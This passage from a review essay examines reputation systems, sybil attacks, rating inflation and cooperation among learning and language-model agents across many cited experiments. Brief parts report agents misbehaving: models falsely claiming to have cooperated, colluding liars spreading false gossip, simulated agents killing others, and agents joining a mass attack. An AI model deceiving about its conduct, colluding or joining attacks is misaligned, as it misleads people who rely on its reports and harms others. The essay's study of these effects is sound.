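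Charging for names would remove the need for such dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players would keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer names that a person can get only once per community. An intermediary certifies each name, and cryptography prevents the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Players can then distrust everyone without a certificate, and full cooperation becomes stable again. But the intermediary has to be able to tell whether two applicants are different people. This is harder with software agents, since one owner can run many copies, so the certificates would probably have to be tied to owners.

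### Inventing friends

An agent can also keep its name and invent other identities to praise it. Computer scientists call these false identities sybils. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* cites a theorem from Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that every symmetric reputation system is vulnerable to sybils. A system is symmetric if reputations depend only on the pattern of who vouches for whom, with no identity trusted in advance. A simple vote count is symmetric, so the theorem would cover karma among AI agents if karma is counted that way.

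Suppose 20 agents have rated one another. An attacker creates 20 false identities and has them rate one another in the same pattern. The attacker's copy of the best-rated agent is now in the same position as the original, so a symmetric system must give it the same reputation, even though the attacker hasn't had to cooperate with anyone.

The remedy is to calculate reputations from the point of view of the agent that asks, starting with the agents it already trusts. False identities can still praise one another, but they can receive trust only through someone outside the attacker's network. Traupman calls full personalisation "a necessary condition for a sybilproof reputation system" and proposes a method that allows it. With this approach, however, an agent no longer has a single reputation. Two honest agents may disagree about a third, and such disagreements ruined stern judging when agents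 kept their own opinions.

### When almost everyone has five stars

Ratings can lose their meaning even if every rater is a real customer. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. In one labour marketplace, the share of workers with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The chance that two workers picked at random both had perfect scores therefore rose from 11% to 72%.

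Filippas and colleagues explain this by raters' reluctance to harm the person they rate. A rating does harm if future customers think it is bad compared with what other people usually get. Raters therefore give scores a little above the average, which raises the average, and a score that used to be good becomes damaging. A designer can't simply remove this harm, because it is also what makes ratings effective.

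Part of the increase came from customers becoming more satisfied. But *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards. When that marketplace introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid as long as their feedback stayed private, but the scores began to inflate once it became public. Private feedback may therefore preserve the information, but only if choosers can still benefit from it in some form.

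Reputation inflation makes good and bad partners hard to tell apart, so agents choose partners by price, chance or visible markers such as the colours in the boat game. It doesn't make bad partners more popular than good ones, but it moves the correlation between reputation and cooperation towards zero, and a cooperative agent gains little from its record.

### Turning against the generous

In the studies described so far, people preferred cooperators but failed to identify them. In some other experiments, people knew who had been generous and wanted to expel them. In *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members From the Group* (2010), the psychologists Craig Parks and Asako Stone set out to study how people react to group members who abuse a shared resource. As expected, participants wanted to expel those members, but many also wanted to expel members who gave a lot to the common pool and took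 little from it.

Further studies replicated the result and ruled out the explanation that participants found the unselfish member confused or unpredictable. Some participants thought this person set an undesirable standard for everyone else, and others saw them as a rule-breaker. Participants only stated their wishes about one extreme case, a person who gave much and took little, so the studies don't show that people reject ordinary cooperators.

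Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), observed people paying to punish cooperators. They ran the same experiment with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In each of ten rounds, four people received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute to a joint project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it cost the contributor a net 0.6 and gave the other three 1.2 in total. Each person could then pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member.

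In some participant pools, people punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had, while in others they punished high contributors as much as low ones. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens, and in some pools the punishment of cooperators cancelled out the benefit of punishing free-riders. Punishment of cooperators was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. It may have been motivated more by revenge for earlier punishment than by resentment of generosity, since people punished for giving too little could guess that high contributors had punished them.

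Under the reputation formula of McKee and colleagues, a similar conflict could arise among artificial agents. Suppose all five members have a cleaning score of 10, and one then raises its score to 20. The average rises to 12, so the other four are 2 below it and lose about 5.4 points each per time step. The generous agent is 8 above it and loses only about 1.4. Unless the cleaner river brings the others enough extra apples, they would be better off by their own objective if the generous agent left. In Cleanup, they could fine it but not expel it.

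### Why people also choose the generous

In other experiments, cooperative people were more popular. In *Nice Guys Finish First* (2006), Charlie Hardy and Mark van Vugt put people in groups where they could benefit either themselves or the group. People gave more when their contributions were public. The most altruistic members gained the highest status, and others most often preferred them as partners. Status also rose with how much people gave up to help. Hardy and van Vugt call this competitive altruism, because people compete to appear generous and the winners get better partners.

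Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested the competition in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (2007). People gave more when a third person would later choose between them and a rival, and that person more often chose the more generous of the two. But people were more sceptical of generosity when the giver had a lot to gain by faking it. That scepticism was reasonable, since some of the extra generosity occurred only because someone was about to choose between the givers.

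The two sets of results probably differ mainly because the people judging the generous person have different stakes. Someone looking for a partner expects to receive the generosity and loses nothing by comparison. A fellow group member also benefits from the generous person's contributions, but is compared with that person when others judge who has given enough. Parks and Stone's participants who complained about an undesirable standard were in this position.

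Participants also had different ways to respond to each other. Barclay and Willer's choosers had to pick one of two people, so they could reward generosity but not punish it. Herrmann and colleagues' participants couldn't leave their group or pick new partners, and they could respond to a particular member only by punishing them. Local norms also matter, since the same rules produced very different behaviour in the 16 pools. Because these experiments differed in several ways at once, they can't show how much each difference contributed. A better test would have the same people judge the same generous person, once as a member of that person's group and once as an outsider looking for a partner.

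An agent could therefore be popular with outsiders but unpopular in its own group, and a single popularity figure would average the two. For artificial agents, the outcome depends on whether their objectives include a comparison with other agents' payoffs. A selfish agent that learns only from its own payoff has no reason to resent a generous partner.

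## Reputation and coalitions among language-model agents

The learners in earlier sections pursued a reward whose formula came from a researcher or an evolutionary process. An agent built on a language model usually has no such formula. Its behaviour comes partly from training on human writing and feedback, and partly from its prompt, the written instructions it gets before it acts. An agent prompted to care only about its own points can still act differently because of its training.

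In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models that instruction and had them play social dilemmas once, with no record of past behaviour. The five newer models nearly always defected, but GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. An owner's instructions are therefore not enough to predict how cooperative an agent will be.

A Q-learner adjusts its estimates after each reward, whereas the language models in these experiments stay fixed and adapt by responding to text, such as the rules, a record of past rounds or their own notes. They don't need an assessment rule, because an agent can read what a partner did and judge it for itself, or describe the partner for others to read.

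### Reputation as a record of moves

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They tested these in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, and whoever named it takes 2 points from the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

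Under repetition, an agent kept the same partner and saw their last three rounds together. Under reputation, it met a random new partner each round and saw what that partner had done in the last three. A fuller record added what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own games, and so on. Simple standing and stern judging need this kind of information because, under both norms, whether a refusal counts against an agent depends on the reputation of the partner it refused.

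After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is above 50%. The agents therefore had enough reason to cooperate, although universal defection was also an equilibrium.

The scores below are average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is what agents get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

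| Arrangement | Score | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no record | 0.07 | ±0.02 |
| Reputation, with the fuller record | 0.23 | ±0.10 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own rounds only | 0.32 | ±0.14 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | ±0.14 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | ±0.08 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on the moves | 0.80 | ±0.04 |

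Reputation was about half as effective as repetition. The fuller record did no better than the short one, but the margins of error overlap too much to show that it did harm. In extra tests with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked slightly better when agents saw fewer past rounds, which fits Tewolde and colleagues' suggestion that models handle long histories badly. It also worked better when another round was less likely, which is harder to explain because a good reputation is less useful if the game may end soon.

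The agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If agents really treat records this way, an agent that has cooperated would gain by discarding its name and returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proposed the reverse arrangement, in which newcomers have to accept worse treatment than veterans.

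Timing could also explain why agents appear to favour partners without a history. Every agent lacks a history in the first round and has one in all later rounds. If cooperation declined over time for any reason, this apparent preference would emerge even if good records had no effect on how agents treated their partners. A researcher could separate the two explanations by introducing newcomers in later rounds and comparing how agents treat them and established cooperators in the same round.

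In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before any agent had a record, most models free-rode or undercut their partners 50–100% of the time. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash were the exceptions, yet they earned the least of the six models under both forms of reputation. The margins of error are wide here too, but there is no sign that a cooperative start raised earnings. Partners were assigned at random, so a good record could not attract them and could help an agent only if its next partner chose to reward it.

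### Reputation as gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had much better results with ALIGN, a system in which agents gossip. Their main test is the one-sided donation game. After each meeting, the donor and the recipient switch roles and move to new partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor directly.

Each round with gossip has three steps:

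1. The donor reads all the public messages so far, consults its own notes and decides whether to help.
2. The recipient, the only other agent that sees the decision, writes a public message about it in one of five tones that range from praise to harsh criticism.
3. The agents review what has happened and update their notes on how best to pursue their own long-term interest.

Zhu and colleagues find that selfish agents have no reason to help if nobody else learns of it. With truthful gossip, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor γ is at least c/b. This is the same condition as for grim trigger between two agents, because the whole population now stops helping a defector, as the single partner does under grim trigger. Universal defection is still an equilibrium if nobody acts on the gossip or if the recipients lie.

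The next table gives cooperation rates for the version of the game with no fixed end and γ = 0.99. Each rate is an average over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 |
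| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The last three models varied a lot between runs, so some of their populations probably cooperated almost fully while others hardly did. The runs were also short. The reported scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so the runs show that agents can start cooperating, but not that cooperation would last hundreds of rounds.

If the agents knew when the game would end, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as the theory predicts for selfish agents. Some of the chat models kept cooperating. A high cooperation rate can therefore come from a model that cooperates only when it benefits from doing so, or from one that cooperates regardless. Both would look alike in the table above, but only the second would keep cooperating once its reputation no longer mattered.

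Zhu and colleagues also tested gossip against agents that abuse it. When one agent always defected and never wrote anything, the others helped it less and less as reports about it spread. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two liars because they compared the gossip with their own experience. When agents could report on their own conduct, some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated, which eventually lowered their earnings.

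None of this tests whether reputation matches cooperation. Zhu and colleagues report reputation as an image score, which depends only on an agent's own moves, so it would match the cooperation rate even if all the gossip were lies.

The tone of the messages would be a better measure, since it reflects what others said about an agent. Agents mostly praised those that helped. When a donor refused, reasoning models usually criticised it, but chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. A defector among chat models may therefore have almost no reputation, rather than a bad one. One could rank the agents by the average tone of the messages about them and compare that ranking with their cooperation rates.

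### Why gossip worked better than records

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reputation can make selfish language-model agents cooperate, but they differ in at least four ways.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent learns about its partner | Moves from the last three rounds | Written judgements from earlier recipients |
| Weight of the next round | 0.8 | 0.99 |
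| Models | Six, playing one another | Results for one model at a time |
| Games behind the figures above | Four different dilemmas | The donation game |

The written judgements are probably important. In the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, agents could draw different conclusions from the same facts about a partner. When an agent condemns a refusal in a public message, the others learn how that agent judges refusals. This brings the population closer to the shared opinions that most assessment rules need to work.

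Zhu and colleagues found some direct evidence for this by replacing the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents hadn't been told which digit was good. Even when they had been told, several models cooperated less than with full messages. But this test didn't change the other three differences.

The mix of models may matter as much. If every agent runs on the same model, an agent that decides to trust a good report will tend to meet others that do the same. The bots in the Junior High Game had a similar advantage when they trained with copies of themselves. In a mixed population, some models defect from the start, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few such agents could spoil cooperation for everyone.

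The effect of γ, the weight on future rounds, is harder to assess. Agents with gossip generally cooperated more as γ rose, especially the reasoning models, while agents with records cooperated more when another round was less likely. So the higher weight probably increased cooperation in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but raising it wouldn't necessarily have done so in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. Running the gossip system with all six models in one population, and then with γ at 0.8, would show how much its success depends on these favourable conditions.

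RepuNet, an earlier system that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, included altruistic agents from the start, according to Zhu and colleagues. Altruists can solve the problem of who cooperates first, because they help before anyone has a reputation. In experiments by Anastassacos, García and colleagues, adding agents with fixed strategies helped Q-learners in a similar way. Cooperation in a population that contains altruists is little evidence of whether selfish agents would build a working reputation system on their own.

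### Whom agents with different morals invite

In all these experiments, chance decided who met whom. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, let agents with different moral types decide whom to invite as partners. The agents live in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers, where they gather plants, hunt, share food, have offspring, and can rob or fight one another. Their prompts give them one of four types:

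- Selfish agents care only about themselves.
- Kin-focused agents also care about their family.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who care about others in return.
- Universal agents care about everyone, including those who have harmed them.

For the invitation experiment, Zhou and colleagues combined the four types with three levels of physical strength to make 12 profiles. They paired each profile with all 12, including itself, and ran ten trials per pairing, for a total of 1,440 trials. All agents had the same health, and no two kin-focused agents belonged to the same family.

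| Agent that invites | Whom it invites |
|---|---|
| Universal | All types |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal and universal agents more than the others |
| Kin-focused | Reciprocal agents most, then universal agents |
| Selfish | Reciprocal and universal agents more than the others |

Popularity broadly followed cooperativeness, since the two most cooperative types received the most invitations. However, kin-focused agents preferred reciprocal agents to universal ones, even though universal agents help everyone. Some explained that a universal agent might not concentrate on their joint work and would also spend time on other partners.

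This explanation comes from what some of the agents wrote when deciding, and a model's stated reason is not always what caused its choice. One could test the explanation by telling the kin-focused agents that each candidate can join only one partnership. If the prospect of divided attention is the cause, their preference for reciprocal agents should shrink or disappear.

Weak agents generally preferred strong partners, so strength also made agents popular for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Selfish agents sometimes preferred weak partners, saying they wanted to monopolise the resources later. An invitation from a selfish agent can therefore mean that it expects to dominate its partner.

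Few of the preferences are mutual. Kin-focused agents most prefer to work with reciprocal agents, which prefer other partners. Reciprocal and universal agents welcome each other, so they are the most likely to form a coalition across types. But this result depends heavily on the prompt, which tells reciprocal agents to help others as long as they are reciprocal or universal. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual behaviour follows from the prompts, and regard only what happens to the types in the long run as a finding of the simulation.

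The experiment also measured willingness more than popularity as defined here. Agents considered candidates one at a time, and inviting one didn't prevent them from inviting another, so universal agents could invite everyone. If they could invite only one partner, they would have to rank the candidates and might choose quite differently.

### When labels replace conduct

Zhou and colleagues started the full simulation with two agents of each type and recorded which types still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

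| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Agents could normally see one another's type, which works like a perfectly accurate reputation for character. When Zhou and colleagues hid the types, agents had to judge one another by conduct. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents helped everyone regardless of type, so they couldn't exclude an ally by mistake. They survived in all four runs, but with so few runs, the difference from the other settings could be partly luck.

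A run with scarce food shows what can happen when agents trust the label alone. In the first step, a reciprocal agent announced that the two selfish agents were a threat and that the others should plan to eliminate them. One selfish agent then repeatedly attacked the other, apparently because it saw an agent of its own type as its most dangerous competitor. The victim never fought back and kept proposing joint hunts to the other agents, who ignored it. A kin-focused agent killed it in step 10. In step 15, the reciprocal and kin-focused agents killed the remaining selfish agent together.

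The victim's offers may not have been sincere, but the others never tested them. Its bad reputation came from its label, and behaving peacefully did not improve that reputation. The agents that killed the second selfish agent had formed a coalition across two moral types, held together at least for a time by a common enemy, much like the group of four in the Junior High Game.

Joint hunts also test whether agents direct benefits to their partners. The agent that strikes the final blow receives all the food and can share it. In most of the hunts that Zhou and colleagues examined, that agent didn't share in proportion to what each hunter had contributed. Sometimes it relied on its memory of who belonged to the team rather than on who had done the work, so a member's standing in the group could matter more than its contribution.

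### Asking agents which coalition they prefer

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) model coalition formation as a hedonic game. Six agents divide themselves into teams to answer questions that require mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. Two agents run on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. They differ in ability and design but were not given different moral aims.

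The agents are not told what they prefer. In each round, an agent sees the current teams and compares its own with one it could join. The method that Guo and colleagues propose, Coalition-of-Thought, takes it through five steps:

1. List what the members of each team are good at.
2. Identify where their skills overlap and what is missing.
3. Estimate how well each team would do the task.
4. Estimate how much effort each team would spend on coordination.
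5. State which team it prefers, or that it has no preference.

One agent can move per round, and the process ends when no agent wants to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues then ask every agent about every alternative three times and take the majority answer. If no agent would rather move, they count the result as Nash stable. They ran 400 such episodes for each method.

| How the agents chose teams | Nash-stable outcomes | Consistency of answers |
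|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% | Not measured |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Highest immediate value per member | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Consistency is how often an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It rises with stability, and Guo and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than perfect rationality. But part of this relationship comes from how stability is measured, because an agent that changes its answers at random will sometimes say in the final check that it wants to leave, even if its team is as good as any other. Larger populations were less stable, with 82.3% of outcomes stable for four agents and 57.2% for ten.

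### What the stability guarantee requires

Guo and colleagues also prove that a stable division must exist under four conditions:

- If an agent values two teams differently, the difference is at least some amount δ.
- Whenever an agent gains by moving, the total value of all the teams rises too.
- Replacing a member with one that is at least as good at everything never makes a team worse.
- An agent reliably recognises the better team when the difference exceeds ε, and ε is less than half of δ.

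In the proof, every move that benefits an agent also raises the total value. There are a finite number of ways to divide the agents into teams, so the total can't keep rising forever, and eventually no agent has a move that benefits it.

The agents in the experiment don't meet the last condition. Guo and colleagues put δ at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04, but they measured values between 0.14 and 0.22. They therefore add a weaker result that depends on consistency. It assumes that 5 of 15 decisions are close, that agents answer these consistently 86% of the time and the rest 98% of the time, and that consistent agents reach a stable division 90% of the time. This gives a minimum of

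0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 35%.

The observed 73.2% is well above this, but the last factor comes from the same experiments that the formula is supposed to predict. With the theoretical minimum for that factor, 0.38, the bound drops to about 14%, which would be compatible with almost any outcome.

A larger problem appears when one works out the values of the teams. For a team of k agents, Guo and colleagues take the best member's score in each of the three skills, average the three scores, and subtract a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3. The members share what is left equally. Here are the values for one of the GPT-4 agents:

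| Team | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Share per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| With its best partner | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| All six agents | 0.76 | 1.54 | −0.13 |

The partner adds only about 0.03 to the team's ability but more than doubles the cost. The same is true of the others. By this formula, each of the six agents gets more than 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any pair, and larger teams are worse still, so the only stable division would be six agents working alone. The difference between working alone and working in a pair is larger than any measured ε, so the agents should have recognised it easily.

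Yet the agents formed teams with an average of about two members. In one episode, a GPT-4 agent joined two others on the grounds that its mathematics would complement their factual knowledge. The 73.2% therefore measures how often agents reported being content with their team, not how often the formula gave them no better option. The formula also contradicts the claim that δ is about 0.08, since this GPT-4 agent's shares with two of its possible partners differ by only about 0.003.

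The agents may have been right to form teams. Guo and colleagues found that teams in mixed populations answered the questions with an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.68–0.76 in populations that used a single model. If the formula penalizes working together too heavily, the agents' stated preferences may be a better guide to a team's value than the formula. The experiment can't settle this because it doesn't compare each agent's accuracy alone with its team's.

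These teams are also not quite coalitions in the sense used here. Their members can't defect, so we can't tell from a team's existence whether they direct cooperation to one another. If members could privately choose between working hard and leaving the work to others, each team would face a social dilemma. Agents would then have to consider a partner's conduct as well as its skills, and the most skilled agents might no longer be the most attractive partners.

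### Karma on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents interact outside an experiment. They vote on each other's contributions, and the votes they receive add up to karma. Karma measures attention rather than cooperation, because an agent can earn it with an amusing post that helps no one and may earn none for quietly giving something up to help another agent.

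There is also evidence that people drove much of the activity on Moltbook. If a person tells an agent what to post, the agent's karma partly reflects that person's skill at attracting votes. Two agents that regularly reply to each other might have the same owner, so a lasting tie between accounts is weak evidence that the agents themselves formed a coalition.

No published study appears to have tested whether agents with more karma cooperate more. A researcher could invite accounts to play the donation game with strangers, with everyone's karma hidden, and compare each account's cooperation rate with its karma. A second round with karma visible would show whether donors favour agents with more karma. The researcher would also need to know which accounts share an owner and which were being steered by a person at the time, since otherwise the results might reflect the owners more than the agents.

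## Changing and reading a mixed population

Someone who runs a population of agents with different owners usually can't retrain them, but may be able to add their own agents. A few well-chosen additions can sometimes change how the rest behave. Adding agents doesn't reveal the other agents' objectives, though, and popularity and reputation often don't either, so researchers have also looked for ways to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour.

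### Seeding a population with cooperators

In 2021, Anastassacos and colleagues found that Q-learners mostly defected even when a central authority assigned reputations by stern judging. When they replaced some of the learners with seeds, agents that never learn and cooperate only with partners that have a good reputation, the remaining learners could be brought to cooperate. The benefit of cooperation was five times what the cooperator gave up. With two seeds among ten agents, the other eight reliably learned to cooperate, and seeding a fifth of the population was also enough at other population sizes.

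A short calculation explains this threshold. Suppose a learner meets a partner with a good name, in a population where everyone except the seeds always defects. If the learner cooperates, it pays c and gets a good name. If it defects, it gets a bad one. The difference matters only if its next partner is a seed, which gives b to a partner with a good name and nothing to one with a bad name. If seeds make up a share s of possible partners, cooperating is worthwhile when

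s × b > c, or s > c/b.

With b = 5c, the threshold is a fifth. In a population of ten, each learner has nine possible partners, so two seeds make up 22% of them and one seed only 11%. Every learner that starts to reciprocate then has the same effect as another seed, which would explain why cooperation rose so suddenly. With the payoffs of Tennant and colleagues, where b = 3c, seeds would have to make up a third of possible partners.

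Seeds have this effect because, unlike Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian and kind agents, they refuse to cooperate with agents that have a bad reputation. If seeds are only software, they are easy to create, but an exploiter could also easily create enough false identities to make up a fifth of a population.

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried an intrinsic reward they call introspection. Each learner's reward was a weighted sum of the payoff from its game and the payoff it would have received against a copy of itself. They compare this to a population in which agents meet their own type more often than chance predicts. If these extra same-type meetings make up a share w of all meetings, a cooperator earns w × b − c more per meeting than a defector, so cooperating is better when w is above c/b, which is again a fifth.

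Yet introspection alone raised cooperation to 75% at most, even with weights well above a fifth. It encourages agents to cooperate but doesn't make them agree on what the two reputation labels mean. Some learners cooperated only with partners labelled good, and others only with partners labelled bad. A few seeds can resolve this disagreement because they all read the labels the same way. With an introspection weight of 0.6, 5% seeds were enough to guarantee at least 90% cooperation. (The printed formula puts this weight on the game's payoff, but the text and charts treat it as the weight on introspection.) This population must have had more than ten agents, since 5% of ten is half an agent.

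Seeding was much less effective without a central authority. When a randomly chosen agent judged each meeting by a rule it had to learn, learners cooperated only 30% of the time, even if half the population were seeds. Adding introspection raised this to 80%. About three-quarters of the time, the agents settled on image scoring of the last move, so reputations in these populations reflected conduct.

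### When cooperation may do harm

The seeds could assume that cooperation was worth encouraging. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can't be sure that it is. Two players have 4 coins each and decide whether to invest them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and divides the result equally, so each invested coin returns f/2 to each player. Investing therefore benefits the pair if f is above 1 but benefits the investor only if f is above 2, which makes the game a social dilemma when f is between 1 and 2.

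Ten learners met in pairs and played games with factors from 0.5 to 3.5. When they knew the factor, they invested 98% of the time at 3.5 and 78% of the time at 1.5. When they saw it with a random error (standard deviation 2), these figures fell to 40% and 16%. The agents often failed to cooperate even when doing so was in their own interest.

Orzan and colleagues then added public reputations and "steering agents", which act like seeds if they estimate that f is at least 1 and defect otherwise. In some runs, 90% of the learners' reward was an intrinsic reward based on playing against themselves. The table gives cooperation rates without and with this intrinsic reward.

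| Factor f | No steering agents | 30% steering | 50% steering | 90% steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.98 / 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 / 0.49 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.81 |
| 3.5 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.55 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.91 |

With at least 50% steering agents, the intrinsic reward significantly lowered cooperation at factors of 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, less cooperation is better for the players, because they get 2 coins each if both invest and keep 4 each if neither does. An agent that imagines playing against itself will therefore prefer to keep its coins. At a factor of 1, investing only moves coins between the players, so a fall in cooperation doesn't reduce their combined total.

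Steering agents raised cooperation even where it did harm, probably because they often misread the game. With this much error, a factor of 0.5 looks like 1 or more about 40% of the time. They also didn't always help where cooperation was valuable. At a factor of 3.5, cooperation without the intrinsic reward was lower with 30% steering agents than with none.

The highest figures need some caution. Steering agents that see the factor with error would read a factor of 1 as lower than 1 half the time, and would then defect. A population in which nine out of ten agents do this can't cooperate 98% of the time. Either the agents had accurate information when Orzan and colleagues measured cooperation, or the averages leave out the steering agents. If the averages include them, some of the rise comes from the steering agents' own cooperation.

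### An added agent that learns the local norm

A seed with a fixed rule works only if the rule suits the population's norm. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method in which an agent learns from its game rewards alone how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. Agents rate one another from −1 to 1 and share their ratings with their neighbours in a social network.

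In one test, a single COOPER agent joined nine agents that defect unless their partner's reputation is above 0.5. All reputations started at 0, so without COOPER the nine would have kept defecting. Each time an agent cooperated, its partner's rating of it rose by 0.25. COOPER learned to cooperate until its reputation passed 0.5 and the others began to cooperate with it, which raised its ratings of them. When COOPER had the most connections in the network, these ratings spread quickly and the nine began to cooperate with one another too.

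COOPER made the population more cooperative to increase its own reward, so an agent doesn't have to be altruistic to do this. But Song and colleagues had programmed the nine defectors to cooperate with anyone who had a good enough reputation. Aggressive agents like those Tennant and colleagues studied gain by defecting against every partner, so they would not have responded.

In another population, COOPER met two agents that always cooperated and seven whose cooperation depended on reputation. It cooperated at a high rate with the seven but slightly less with the two, whose cooperation it would receive anyway. Song and colleagues explain that it didn't fully exploit the two because gossip would have damaged its reputation. Its good reputation was therefore compatible with a selfish objective.

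When ten COOPER agents learned together in a network where everyone was connected, they developed a more unusual norm. An agent lowered its rating of a partner after cooperating with it and raised the rating after defecting against it. Since agents cooperated with partners they rated above −0.3, two agents that started with ratings of 0 would both cooperate, then both defect, and keep alternating. The ratings coordinated when the agents cooperated and defected, but each rating depended on the rater's own actions, so it did not directly measure the partner's conduct.

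COOPER also depends on honest gossip. In populations of ten on a network with hubs, the cooperation rate fell from 0.73 to 0.47 when agents could manipulate the ratings they shared. Even with honest gossip, larger populations given the same amount of training cooperated less, at rates of 0.40 among 30 agents and 0.34 among 60.

In all three sets of experiments, the learners being influenced were alike or followed rules that responded to reputation, so the results may not carry over to agents with other objectives. The AI evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in a much larger test joined one attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). This shows that agents from one developer can act jointly in large numbers, but it is not evidence about whether agents with different aims would do the same.

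### Populations with diverse preferences

Another way to change a population is to vary how much its members value one another's rewards. In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, each with a social value orientation between 0° (selfish) and 90° (purely altruistic). Random groups of five played Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which a patch of apples never recovers once agents have emptied it.

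All agents in a uniform population had the same angle, while those in a diverse population had angles that varied around a mean, with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°. The equality score is 1 when all agents receive the same reward and 0 when one agent receives all the reward.

| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
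| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Diverse, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Diverse, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In a population of uniform altruists, each agent wants the others to receive the reward, but someone has to pick the apples. Most of them ended up working for the group while a few took the rewards, which explains the low equality. Agents in a diverse population can divide the work according to their preferences. McKee and colleagues examined one such population in each game and found that agents with higher angles cleaned more in Cleanup and more often spared the last apple of a patch in HarvestPatch.

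The evidence that diversity itself helps is weaker than it looks in the table. Diverse and uniform populations can be compared fairly only at a mean of 45°, the one mean they share. At that mean, diversity made no clear difference in HarvestPatch, where diverse populations varied widely, and returns in Cleanup were close to zero for both kinds of population. The diverse populations that did well in Cleanup differed from the uniform altruists in both mean angle and spread. Testing a uniform population at 75° would show which difference mattered.

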